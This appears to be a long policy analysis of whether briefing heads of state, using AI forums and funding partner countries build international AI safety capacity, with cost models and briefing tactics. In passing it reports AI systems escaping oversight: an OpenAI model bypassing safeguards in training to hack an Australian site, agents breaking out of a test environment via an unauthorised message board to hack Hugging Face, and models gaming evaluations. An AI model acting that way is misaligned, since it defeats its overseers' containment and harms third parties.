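# Briefing Heads of State, Using AI Policy Forums and Funding Partner Countries: How Well These Measures Build International AI Safety Capacity

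## The three measures and the doubt about them

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but people use them everywhere, and an accident or attack in one country can harm another. Governments worried about dangerous AI therefore get advice on what to do abroad, much of which recommends three measures: raising the risk with heads of state through diplomats, working through existing AI policy forums, and using foreign aid to help other countries build the ability to manage the risk themselves.

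*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a plan that the US State Department had commissioned, proposed all three measures. Within weeks, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024) that he had no objection to them but doubted they would achieve much. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, mostly agreed with the plan's assessment of the danger, so his doubt is more interesting than a hostile critic's would be.

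### Where the plan came from

The authors worked at Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs government employees on AI. Edouard and Jeremie Harris are brothers who had previously run an AI start-up; Mark Beall had been an official at the Defense Department. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams deal with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, put out a tender in October 2022. The bureau wanted a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the dangers it monitors. Gladstone won the contract, worth $250,000, and delivered 247 pages on 26 February 2024. (Mowshowitz gives the length as 284 pages, or 161 without the appendices, references and acknowledgements.)

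The plan gives the authors' own views, according to a notice on its first page, and does not state US policy. The department did not answer TIME's question about what the bureau had decided.

Harris and colleagues spent thirteen months on the work and consulted more than two hundred people: officials in the US, British and Canadian governments, cloud providers, AI safety organisations, security and computing experts, and contacts at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris added that the team had sought out sceptics of AI risk and had held workshops where weapons of mass destruction experts from across the US government attacked the draft recommendations. That is decent preparation for a plan about American companies and American law, but it looks thinner for the international part. The three governments they name are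 all wealthy allies, and none is an obvious candidate for foreign assistance.

The Harris brothers' experience of briefing officials is a small piece of evidence. They told TIME that they began briefing the US government in 2021, and that many officials at the early sessions agreed the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible for them. Late that year the brothers found the nonproliferation bureau, which had a mandate covering emerging technologies, and the tender followed in 2022. By their account, officials agreed readily, but action came only after the brothers reached an office responsible for the issue. The brothers sell briefings, which is a reason to discount their account somewhat, though it doesn't especially flatter their trade.

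Jeremie Harris said in VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* that before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, almost any policymaker would take a clearly explained warning seriously but would not know what to do about it. Afterwards, he said, opinion polarised. Edouard Harris (2025) recalled strong resistance behind the scenes to printing the words "extinction" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in the plan. The plan defines AGI as a system able to outperform humans in every economically and strategically relevant domain. By 2025, he thought, such caution no longer served any purpose.

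### The fifth line of effort

Harris and colleagues divide their plan into five "lines of effort". Under the first, the US executive branch would impose interim safeguards within one to three years, including controls on the supply of advanced chips. The second would train US officials and prepare for AI emergencies, and the third would fund safety research and standards. Under the fourth, from the fourth year onwards, Congress would create a regulatory agency with licensing powers and pass a law on liability.

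The fifth line of effort takes the safeguards abroad, through four actions:

- building a domestic and international consensus on catastrophic AI risks and the safeguards they call for;
- writing those safeguards into international law;
- founding an International AI Agency to monitor and verify that countries keep to them;
- setting up, with allies and partners, a control regime for the AI supply chain.

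The three measures belong to the consensus-building stage, in item 5.2.1.1 on educating policymakers. The plan's executive summary omits this detail, so the wording comes from Mowshowitz's review. As he reports it, US missions (embassies and permanent delegations) would engage heads of state, the government would use existing AI policy forums, and foreign assistance would build partner capacity. Under the next item, the US ambassador to the United Nations would start a process towards an intergovernmental commission on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Treaty law, the international agency and the supply-chain regime come later in the document.

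They also come later. Edouard Harris told VentureBeat that the international frameworks should follow once the United States had stabilised the immediate situation and strengthened its own safety capabilities. The executive summary also includes "near-term diplomatic actions", which probably means that briefings, forums and aid could start early and prepare other governments for rules that the United States would adopt first.

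Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the US federal approach in mid-2026 as voluntary, focused on security and putting adoption first, which is very different from a licensing agency. An American diplomat who followed the plan's advice today would have no domestic licensing regime to present as a model, so the three measures would have to be worth doing without one.

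### What Mowshowitz doubted

Mowshowitz published his review on 21 March 2024, ten days after the plan became public. He thought its interventions pointed in the right direction, and his main criticism was that the example limits on computing power were far too strict. About the three measures he wrote only that he had no objection, "but it does not seem that effective?"

That is his whole verdict, and the question mark is his. He gave no example of a failed briefing or a wasted grant, so it is an informed hunch. His comments on the neighbouring items give a better idea of what may have bothered him.

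Mowshowitz pointed out that a UN group was already meeting and could not see what need the proposed UN commission would fill. He had a point, because four days later the UN's advisory group gave member states its own list of proposed bodies, as Devex's *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* reported. The list included a scientific panel reporting every six months, a contact group of governments meeting annually, and a public-private partnership for capacity building in developing countries. Mowshowitz admitted, though, that he had no better concrete path to suggest.

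Mowshowitz asked how anyone would put safeguards into international law. The authors acknowledge a security dilemma, in which each state fears that restraining itself will leave it exposed to unrestrained rivals. He saw no way out of that dilemma in the plan and wondered whether the answer was simply more summits.

Mowshowitz's sharper question was why China would sign up to a plan that gives the United States and its friends control of the supply chain for advanced AI. A regime has to either bring China in or function without it, and he found no account of how this one would do either. Strict limits on computing power make the second option harder, because the countries that accept them slow themselves down.

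CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* records that China strongly supported a global framework at the launch of that UN forum, and that the United States was absent. Brookings adds that China is building up its own proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. These later events don't answer Mowshowitz's question about limits on AI development, because a government can praise global governance without accepting a limit on its own AI development.

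How much this weakens the three measures depends on their purpose. Briefings and aid lose most of their value if they matter only as steps towards a treaty and nobody can say how that treaty would come about. But if a country is safer simply because its officials can recognise and contain an AI incident, the measures keep most of their value even if China stays out of a treaty.

### Effective at what

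The three measures are effective to the extent that they build AI safety capacity, which is a government's working ability to assess AI systems, set and enforce rules for them, and respond when they cause harm. This capacity consists of people, legal powers, access to the systems, equipment and a budget. A ministry with none of these has no capacity, even if it has published a good national AI strategy. Some governments house part of their capacity in an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced systems and advises on their risks, whatever its official name. A partner country is one that another government or an international body is trying to help build this capacity.

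Foreign assistance is public money, training, equipment or expertise that one government or international body gives to another country. A forum is a standing or recurring meeting of governments on AI policy. Examples are the G7 group of large rich democracies, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the series of AI summits, and processes at the UN. Forums mostly produce declarations, which are joint political statements without legal force. A national commitment is one government's promise to carry out a specific act itself. It is narrower than a declaration and more useful to an evaluator, because others can check whether the government kept it.

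Evaluators of public programmes usually separate three levels of result. Outputs are what a programme directly produces, such as trained officials. Outcomes are what changes because of it, such as a working unit that tests models. Impact is what those changes do to the risk. Applied to the three measures, the levels look like this:

| Measure | Output | Outcome | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing a head of state | The leader hears the case | The leader gives an office a mandate and a budget | The office prevents or limits harm |
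| Using an existing forum | Governments agree a declaration | A government makes a national commitment and carries it out | Developers abandon a dangerous practice |
| Foreign assistance | Officials complete a course | The ministry runs a unit that tests AI models | The unit catches a serious fault in time |

Most disagreements about whether these measures "work" confuse outputs, outcomes and impact. Gladstone's own briefings, for example, were outputs, while the tender was a modest outcome, since a government office spent money on a question it had previously left alone. The impact, if any, is unknown because the State Department has not said what it did with the answer.

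The measure's effect also depends on what would have happened without it. ChatGPT came out the month after the tender and drew the attention of officials across Washington to AI, so the bureau might well have commissioned something similar in 2023 even if it had never met the Harris brothers.

### The case for the measures, and the harder doubt

The three measures have more merit than Mowshowitz's one line suggests. They are cheap, because embassies already have staff, forums already meet, and a training programme costs far less than a regulatory agency. They also do not need a treaty. A president can instruct ambassadors immediately, and although aid requires money from Congress, it does not require China's consent. Measures this cheap can be worth taking even if they succeed only occasionally, although leaders have little time and a meeting on AI displaces one on another subject.

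The better argument for the three measures is that the later steps cannot work without them. An International AI Agency that monitors compliance needs competent officials to work with in each government, and a supply-chain regime needs officials who can tell a suspicious chip order from an ordinary one. A government that cannot assess an AI system cannot independently check whether its neighbours or its own companies are keeping their word.

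Many governments are starting with very little capacity. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were party to all of them and 118 were party to none. Membership is a poor proxy for capacity, but a gap this wide is still informative. The UN's scientific panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, has since warned that poorer nations may be unable to inspect or audit systems on which they increasingly depend, The Next Web (2026) reported in July. The panel also counted more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines worldwide and noted that hardly anyone tests whether they work.

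A stronger version of the doubt accepts all of this but holds that the effort goes to the wrong place. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) argues that the UN has produced an impressive volume of work on how countries receive and use AI but has no meaningful presence where companies build, evaluate and release frontier systems. According to the article, no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a leading laboratory. Even many well-trained ministries would not fill that gap if none of them had access to the laboratories.

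How much the objection applies depends on the risk. Harris and colleagues worry about weaponisation, in which people use AI to carry out attacks, and loss of control, in which developers can no longer contain a system. Attackers can operate from anywhere and strike anywhere, so a partner country that can detect and respond to AI-assisted attacks directly reduces the harm. Loss of control would most likely begin inside one of a few companies. Mowshowitz said that most of his worry concerned OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or a similar company that caught up with them. Capacity in a country with no such company helps reduce this risk mainly indirectly, through control of chips and data centres on its territory or pressure on the governments that host the companies.

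In March 2024 both sides based their arguments largely on what they expected the measures to do. By late 2026 many governments and the UN were using all three measures, and Brookings cited a new AI for Good Global Commission that pairs chief executives with heads of state. The measures can now be judged on their record in AI, as well as in older fields such as nuclear security.

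## Deciding what capacity a partner country needs

A donor has to start by naming something the partner government should be able to do, then work out how doing it would lower a risk, and whose risk that is. If it promises only to "build AI capacity", it can count almost any workshop as a success. Five functions should be considered separately: testing AI systems before the public uses them; responding to AI-enabled cyberattacks and other incidents; securing chips, data centres and model files; setting conditions for market access; and taking part in international verification. They require different staff and legal powers, and few countries need all five equally.

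### How each function would lower a risk

Testers get access to a model, set it tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard, and report the result to somebody who can act on it. The test lowers risk only if somebody acts, for example if the developer repairs the fault or a ministry decides not to buy the product.

Partner countries have an advantage in testing AI models in their own languages. A few languages dominate the data that developers use to train these models, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might therefore still answer it in a language that its developer barely checked, and local testers are well placed to notice. Fixing such a flaw would help speakers of that language most, but it would also protect people elsewhere, because anyone with a translation tool can exploit the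 flaw.

Other kinds of testing are getting harder even for experts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, and exploit loopholes in the tests. The UK's AI safety institute warned in July that lower-budget tests may understate a model's hacking abilities (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). AI agents are also hard to test because they carry out a task in many steps. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate them, explained in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake along the way.

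A small unit could therefore give its minister false reassurance, which is arguably worse than no test. This risk is lower when the unit tests narrow questions, such as whether the chatbot that the health ministry wants to buy gives dangerous advice in the national language.

Incident response has a clear recent example. In August 2026, researchers reported two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, that let an attacker take over a server without a password. AI tools, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, helped them, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline*. PHP's developers kept the flaws confidential while they prepared a fix, but details leaked in October, the day before the fix came out, as Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026) reported.

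Dutch authorities took the national digital identity service offline, and local government websites in France were taken offline at the request of the national cybersecurity agency. Ukraine's response team told operators to install the update, look for signs of a break-in, change passwords if they found such signs, and report back, according to LB.ua's *Українські фахівці пояснили як захистити сервери від атак через PHP* (2026).

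To cope with a day like that, a government's team needs foreign contacts to hear of the flaw, an inventory to know which public systems contain it, legal powers to patch or disconnect them, and skilled analysts to tell afterwards whether anyone got in. A gap in any of these can make the others ineffective. Old software makes this harder. LB.ua noted that PHP versions before 8.2 will get no official fix, and *European governments shut down online services as hackers exploit critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) cites security experts who expected small sites with limited technical resources to stay exposed well after the update.

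Nobody yet knows how much harm the shutdowns prevented. MercoPress' *Global alert over two critical PHP flaws forces government websites offline* (2026) reported attempted attacks but no confirmed successes by 22 October. A competent team benefits the partner country's own citizens most, but it also helps other countries, because attackers use hijacked servers to attack other targets.

Security for chips, data centres and model files mostly protects people abroad. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to strip out its safeguards. A host country's government can make theft harder by licensing data centres, inspecting their physical and digital security, and prosecuting insiders who leak weights. It can also make it harder for buyers excluded by export controls to get chips, by running customs checks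 and keeping a register of where each shipment ends up.

The standards for this work are still unsettled. A report by the US think tank Institute for Progress on automated AI research recommends that American agencies agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. A partner country that wanted to inspect its data centres today would probably have to improvise some of the rules.

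Conditions for market access rely on a company's wish to sell in the country. The government allows the company to offer an AI product only if it shares test results, reports serious incidents and names a contact for the authorities. This reduces risk if the company improves the product instead of ignoring the rule or leaving the market. The World Bank warns that such rules provide no safeguard in practice without strong enforcement capacity. A ministry can start on a smaller scale by writing the conditions into its own purchasing contracts, which may not need a new law. Improvements to the product benefit local users, and also users abroad if the company makes the same change everywhere.

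International verification means checking that governments or companies keep to an agreed limit on AI development. They would declare their large data centres, inspectors or instruments would check the declarations, experts would assess any anomalies, and other governments would respond to a breach. A partner country could offer access to its territory, or supply inspectors whom two rival powers each trust more than the other's inspectors.

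Verification capacity could lower everyone's risk, but it needs an agreement to verify and tools that work. The tools are at an early stage; the Institute for Progress is still recommending testbeds, prize competitions and the construction of a first fully verifiable data centre. It wants countries with national AI institutes to develop verification skills together. But it also wants US intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor computing power unilaterally, which would make some partners less necessary. For most partner countries, the value of building verification capacity now depends on whether a treaty is agreed later.

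### The objection that partner countries are the wrong place

The main objection to these measures is that training officials in other countries gives them no say over the few companies, mostly in the United States and China, that build frontier AI. The World Bank's findings support this objection: a handful of economies produce most AI models, and few can build the most advanced hardware, data centres and models. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which roughly indicates how many firms see themselves as working near the frontier.

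Computing power is just as unevenly distributed. The World Bank projects that the largest American AI companies will spend more on infrastructure than many countries produce in a year. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), put the four companies' planned capital spending for the year at about $725 billion. A government with a few million dollars for AI safety cannot match their equipment or salaries.

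This objection is even stronger because a system can do harm while its developer is still training it, before any foreign ministry has had a chance to test it. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Australia is a rich country and a close US ally, but an Australian rule requiring companies to submit models for testing before release would not have prevented the hack, because it happened during training.

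Government testers have limited influence even in the country where the AI companies are based. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, is part of the Commerce Department. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the department restricted its export, yet its findings seem to have had little effect on the decision. If testers inside the responsible department struggle to influence its decisions, a unit in a distant partner country will find it even harder.

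That unit would also depend on others for access to models. The June restrictions on Anthropic showed that the US government can cut foreign users off from a model at short notice. Testers don't need permission to examine open models, whose weights anyone can download. But the World Bank reports that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

The sceptic would therefore fund the US centre before a ministry abroad. The Institute for Progress estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it, and put its operating budget at about $15 million. A donor who believes that most of the danger begins inside American companies could reasonably want to fill that gap first.

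### How well the replies hold up

The most convincing reply is that harm crosses borders and much of the defence has to happen where it arrives. The World Bank lists several cases. In December 2025, hackers used Anthropic's model Claude to attack Mexican government agencies and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. An espionage group used the same model to try to breach about thirty targets in 2025 and succeeded in a few. Amazon's researchers found in 2026 that hackers with widely available AI tools had breached 600 firewalls in dozens of countries.

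A Mexican response team can disconnect a Mexican server or reset a Mexican official's password, which no office in Washington can do. It can also help when a developer loses control of an AI system, because an agent that tries to break into other people's computers faces whatever defences their owners have. But the team can only limit the damage from such an incident. It can't stop a company from building a more dangerous system next year, and it might not make much difference against a sufficiently capable one. The need for local responders is therefore a good argument for funding incident response, but a weak one for funding testing units or national AI strategies.

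Some partners matter because of what is on their territory. A country that hosts a large data centre can inspect it, and one that makes a component with few substitutes has some bargaining power. The World Bank notes that developing countries produce several minerals essential to AI hardware. It is hard to see how they could use these minerals to improve AI safety, though, because a government would have to threaten to withhold exports it needs to sell, over a risk that may seem remote to its voters.

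The countries with the most valuable positions in the AI supply chain often don't need aid. The World Bank finds that the signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration, a US-led agreement on that supply chain, already have strong defence and trade ties with the United States. The supply-chain argument for funding a partner holds only for a short list of host countries, and a donor who relies on it should be able to name the data centre or factory it has in mind.

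Buyers could also jointly demand conditions that none of them could obtain alone. The World Bank thinks that cooperation gives developing countries more leverage, though how much depends on what companies would lose by refusing. Bengio and colleagues estimate that probably fewer than 10 per cent of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with more than half in some countries. Business customers offer more leverage, because adoption among firms in developing countries has risen sharply to match the US rate, according to the World Bank.

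However, many of these countries depend on a few large economies to buy their exports, so a powerful government that sided with its companies could retaliate against countries that made a joint demand. A group of buyers might well win easy concessions from a company, such as notice of serious incidents or test results in the buyers' languages, but it is very unlikely to persuade a company to abandon a training run.

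A donor can also offer capacity in exchange for a partner's cooperation, for example by equipping a response team in return for data centre inspections or help in tracing chips. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent, since it requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections and promises them cooperation on civilian nuclear technology. Under such an arrangement, the donor no longer has to claim that the partner's capacity will itself make frontier AI safer. An evaluator should then judge the programme by what the donor received in return. If the aim was access to a data centre and no inspections took place, the programme failed, even if the response team is excellent.

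A government outside the United States can influence a frontier model before its public release if the developer cooperates, as the United Kingdom has shown. The UK's institute tests models made by American companies, although it has no direct regulatory powers. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 lists several vulnerabilities that the institute found, and so does Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models. Neither company's documentation lists any found by the US centre. The UK example doesn't show whether a partner country could afford to do the same.

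### What this capacity costs

Britain's AI Security Institute is expensive. By its own account, it has £66 million a year, more than a hundred technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. Leading companies let it test models before release. Mint's *AI oversight* calls it the best-funded agency of its kind in the world and reports that it received £240 million from the government in 2025. In October 2026, ministers promised another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

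The US centre is much smaller. It received $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, received $1.85 billion, according to a letter from members of Congress on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The Associated Press puts the US centre's budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer says the UK has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. These ratios probably differ because of a $10 million government loan, spread over two years, which the Institute for Progress includes in its figure of $15 million.

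Even on that budget, the centre has good access to developers' models. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that it has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and has completed more than forty evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often switch off or weaken a model's safeguards for these tests so that evaluators can see what it can do. According to *Who is Arvind Raman?* in the Financial Express, the centre also works with Anthropic and OpenAI.

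The centre's recent history suggests that a partner government could fund a similar unit and copy its organisation chart, yet still get one that nobody listens to. In April the White House removed one director after four days, and his successor resigned within months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, Transformer reports. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence but still had no permanent head, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press.

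Access is also less consistent than the agreements suggest. The Institute for Progress notes that the US agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure against hackers still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release. If a company or a government is slow to give that agency a model, a small partner country should not count on early access.

The most useful planning figures come from the Institute for Progress's cost model for the US centre, which allows about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including salary and overheads. In the model, a minimal centre would cost $26 million. It could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards but would have little time for international partners. The figures use American prices and a senior pay rate for everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators, but they may understate the cost of the best researchers.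 According to FedScoop, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that government struggles to recruit testers because they can easily earn more in the private sector. At the same hearing, the congressman behind a bill giving the centre $20 million a year said it would eventually need closer to $100 million.

Many countries already have incident response teams, but the poorest mostly don't. The World Bank counts more than 500 computer security incident response teams in high-income countries. It found only six low-income countries with a team in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the leading international association in the field. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the second counts countries rather than teams and would leave out any country whose teams never joined the association.

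Experts cited in Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience* similarly estimate that only 20 per cent of low-income countries have a fully functional team. About 25 countries count as low-income, so that would be roughly five.

Donors know how to set up such teams. The World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) lists new national teams in Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic, and an upgraded one in Rwanda. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the teams would perform on a day like the one in October.

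### A small state with $3 million a year

An imaginary state has $3 million a year to spend, no large data centre, no chip industry and only a part-time response team. It can fund a testing unit, build a proper national response team, or pay into services it shares with its neighbours. The figures for local pay, team size and regional fees are assumptions, and real costs would vary widely.

At the American rate of $350,000 per person, plus the same cost model's allowances for further overheads, contractors and computing, $3 million pays for six or seven people. About $200,000 would go on computing. If the state paid local salaries and each employee cost $100,000 in total, the same budget would pay for about 23 people, but anyone able to test a frontier model could earn far more abroad. The computing budget would be no larger, which matters given the British warning about cheap evaluations.

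Local salaries go further for a response team, because much of its work is steady and does not require world-class researchers. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five employees, after allowing for leave. Keeping two on duty would take ten, and another five could keep the inventory of public systems, investigate break-ins and train ministry staff. At $100,000 each, these fifteen people would cost $1.5 million, leaving the other half of the budget for monitoring tools and replacing old software.

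Nine states with budgets of $3 million each would have to pool all their money to pay for the minimal $26 million testing centre. If ten such states contributed $1 million each, they would have $10 million, as much as Congress gives the US centre, and each would keep $2 million for itself.

| Option | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| National testing unit, $3 million | Test the products that ministries want to buy, in the national language; advise on contract terms | Insist on seeing unreleased models; run costly evaluations of hacking skills; block a release abroad |
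| National response team, $3 million | Warn ministries, patch or disconnect their systems, and investigate break-ins at any hour | Judge a model before it reaches the country; stop a foreign developer from losing control of one |
| Regional services, $1 million from each of ten states | Test in languages that members share; bargain with suppliers jointly; lend specialists | Order a member's ministry to go offline; help every member at once |

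The last limit in the table concerns emergencies that hit several members at once. Sharing specialists works well when emergencies come at different times, as with ambulances. The PHP flaws struck everyone on the same Wednesday, so a state that relied entirely on the regional team would have been competing with nine others for its help. AI-assisted discovery will probably make such days more common. Geo News reported that the number of software vulnerabilities found in 2026 was on course to be roughly double the previous year's record.

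For this state, the sensible choice is probably to put $2 million into a national response team and $1 million into the regional service. The national team would keep its fifteen people but have only $500,000 for tools and software, so the old systems would take longer to replace. The regional service would do the testing and negotiate with suppliers, since those tasks gain most from scale and are usually not urgent.

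A country in different circumstances would need different capacity. If a company planned to build a large data centre there, securing it would come first, ideally at the company's expense. A country that already had a good response team would benefit more from a few people testing AI systems in the national language. One whose neighbours could not agree on a shared budget might do better to buy services from a larger country.

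The state and its donor should then write the choice down as a target specific enough to show whether they missed it. "Strengthened cyber resilience" is too vague. A better target would be that, within three years, the national team can identify every ministry website running a given piece of software within two hours of a warning and take those sites offline within four. An evaluator could test that with an unannounced drill.

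## Briefing a head of state

To meet a target such as taking affected ministry websites offline within four hours, a partner government needs someone who can adopt the target, fund it and overrule a minister who objects. In many countries only the head of state or government can do that, especially when several ministries share the problem. This is the practical reason to send ambassadors to presidents and prime ministers, as the State Department plan proposed.

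### How a warning reaches a leader

Ambassadors have the most formal route. An embassy gets instructions from its capital, asks the leader's office for a meeting and delivers a message that officials on both sides have often discussed beforehand. The drawback is that ambassadors speak for their government, whatever their own views. President Trump has dismissed AI risks as a "hoax", according to Geo News' *Six big takeaways from a turbulent week of UN diplomacy* (2026), so an American ambassador who followed the plan today would be warning a foreign leader about a danger that Trump plays down.

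National security staff and science advisers write the notes that leaders read before a meeting and handle the follow-up. In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Even if a visitor persuaded the president, Kratsios could still be in charge of the follow-up.

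The most receptive official may also be one whose job seems unrelated to AI. Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*, reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an American proposal for notifying China of AI incidents that affect national security.

Leaders readily meet the heads of AI companies because they want investment and because the company heads know their own systems best. On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, briefed the UN Security Council, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Amodei told the council that badly managed AI could put all of humanity at risk. Leaders have some reason to be wary of such warnings, since a company may want rules that burden its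 smaller rivals, or may want to advertise how powerful its products are. But a chief executive who warns of danger also invites regulation of his own company, which makes him a little more credible than an ordinary lobbyist.

The executives at that meeting were also speaking largely to people who brief heads of state, rather than to the leaders themselves. The French foreign minister chaired it, Kratsios spoke for the United States, and an ambassador spoke for China.

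Informal expert delegations can raise a subject before governments are ready to discuss it officially. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe their six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April, shortly before Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. They went to discuss loss of control with Chinese researchers, officials and industry representatives. Steven Kelly is a retired FBI agent who twice served on the White House's national security staff, and Karson Elmgren studies China at a think tank. Mark Beall co-wrote the State Department plan, which recommended official briefings, and has since been giving private briefings himself.

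The three spoke at two conferences, but they had some of their most substantive conversations in hallways and over meals. Visitors like these can suggest ideas that neither government has to defend in public, but they can't promise anything, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether they changed anything. Kelly and colleagues concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue, but this is unsurprising because they had travelled there to promote it. They report that the Wall Street Journal confirmed while they were still in China that AI would be on the summit agenda. Their trip is very unlikely to have put AI on the agenda, though it may have improved what officials said about it.

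Campaign groups seldom see the leader. They brief members of parliament, who can question ministers, and they organise voters.

Leaders also warn one another. In November Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation on AI* that countries exposed to decisions made elsewhere should help shape them. The president of another small island may well listen to Mottley more readily than to an American expert. Guterres, whose term ends in December, said in Bridgetown that he would advise his successor to pay particular attention to controlling AI, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

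### What to ask for, and which danger to describe first

Asking a leader to name the official responsible and set a date for a report is better than asking them to "take AI seriously". A leader can agree to take AI seriously and then do nothing, as the Harris brothers' first audiences in Washington did. In a country with little capacity, a named official and a report date are probably the most useful things to ask for.

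The request should also be for something the listener controls. Slodkowski reported that Guterres asked leaders at the General Assembly in September to create the conditions for "responsible pacing of AI". Only a few of those leaders govern a country with an AI company that could slow its work.

Briefers then have to decide whether to start with a concrete threat, such as a cyberattack, or with loss of control. The usual argument for the concrete threat is that security officials respond to scenarios they can picture. If an attacker destroys a tax office's data, for example, a known agency has to deal with it. Loss of control has no obvious attacker and, in most countries, no agency in charge. France used concrete threats when it convened the Security Council. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes knowledge with harmful uses easier to obtain in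 the cyber, biological and chemical fields, which would bring AI within the Council's remit.

Leaders tend to solve the problem they are briefed on. A president who hears about hackers may pay for firewalls and a response team, and then consider the matter closed. Those purchases are sensible, but the briefer may have been worried about loss of control over AI.

A leader who hears that AI is a formidable weapon may also want to have it. *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, used one speech at the Assembly both to call for the capacity to audit frontier models and to say that France intended to take part in the race to develop them. There is no sign that a briefing caused this, but it shows that a leader can accept that AI is dangerous and still think his own country should build more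 of it.

Kelly and colleagues started with loss of control instead, but tried to make it familiar. Kelly presented a method that intelligence agencies use to spot early signs of a crisis, adapted to AI systems that escape human control. Officials who doubt the danger can at least recognise the procedure. The method also leads to a modest request that somebody watch for the signs.

An incident in July 2026 made the choice less stark because it was both a cyberattack and a loss of control. A swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of its test environment, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's summary of the UN scientific panel's account. A briefer can describe the break-in first and then ask why OpenAI could not contain its own agents. A leader who hears only about the break-in will probably order better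 patching, but one who also considers the failure to contain the agents might ask the company for an explanation or order officials to report any incident in which an AI agent acted against instructions.

### Experiments on persuading officials

Nobody has randomly assigned briefings to heads of state. Researchers have done it with less powerful politicians, and they got very different results.

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) reports an experiment with 76 legislators in an American state legislature. Zelizer randomly chose four of 16 bills on which a staff member of the bipartisan veterans' caucus would brief each legislator in person. The staffer explained the problem, the cost and the change in the law, without recommending a vote. All 76 agreed to a meeting. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills on which they had been briefed and 8.1 per cent of those on which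 they had not. After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, Zelizer estimated the effect at 5 percentage points.

Nearly all of that gain came from legislators who had often supported the same sponsor's other bills. The briefings made hardly any difference among legislators who had little in common with the sponsor. One bill had a serious drafting error, and legislators who had heard about it were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill, even though the sponsor had corrected the error by then. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single bill that Zelizer picked out afterwards, but it is still a useful warning to anyone who plans to brief a leader in support of a weak proposal.

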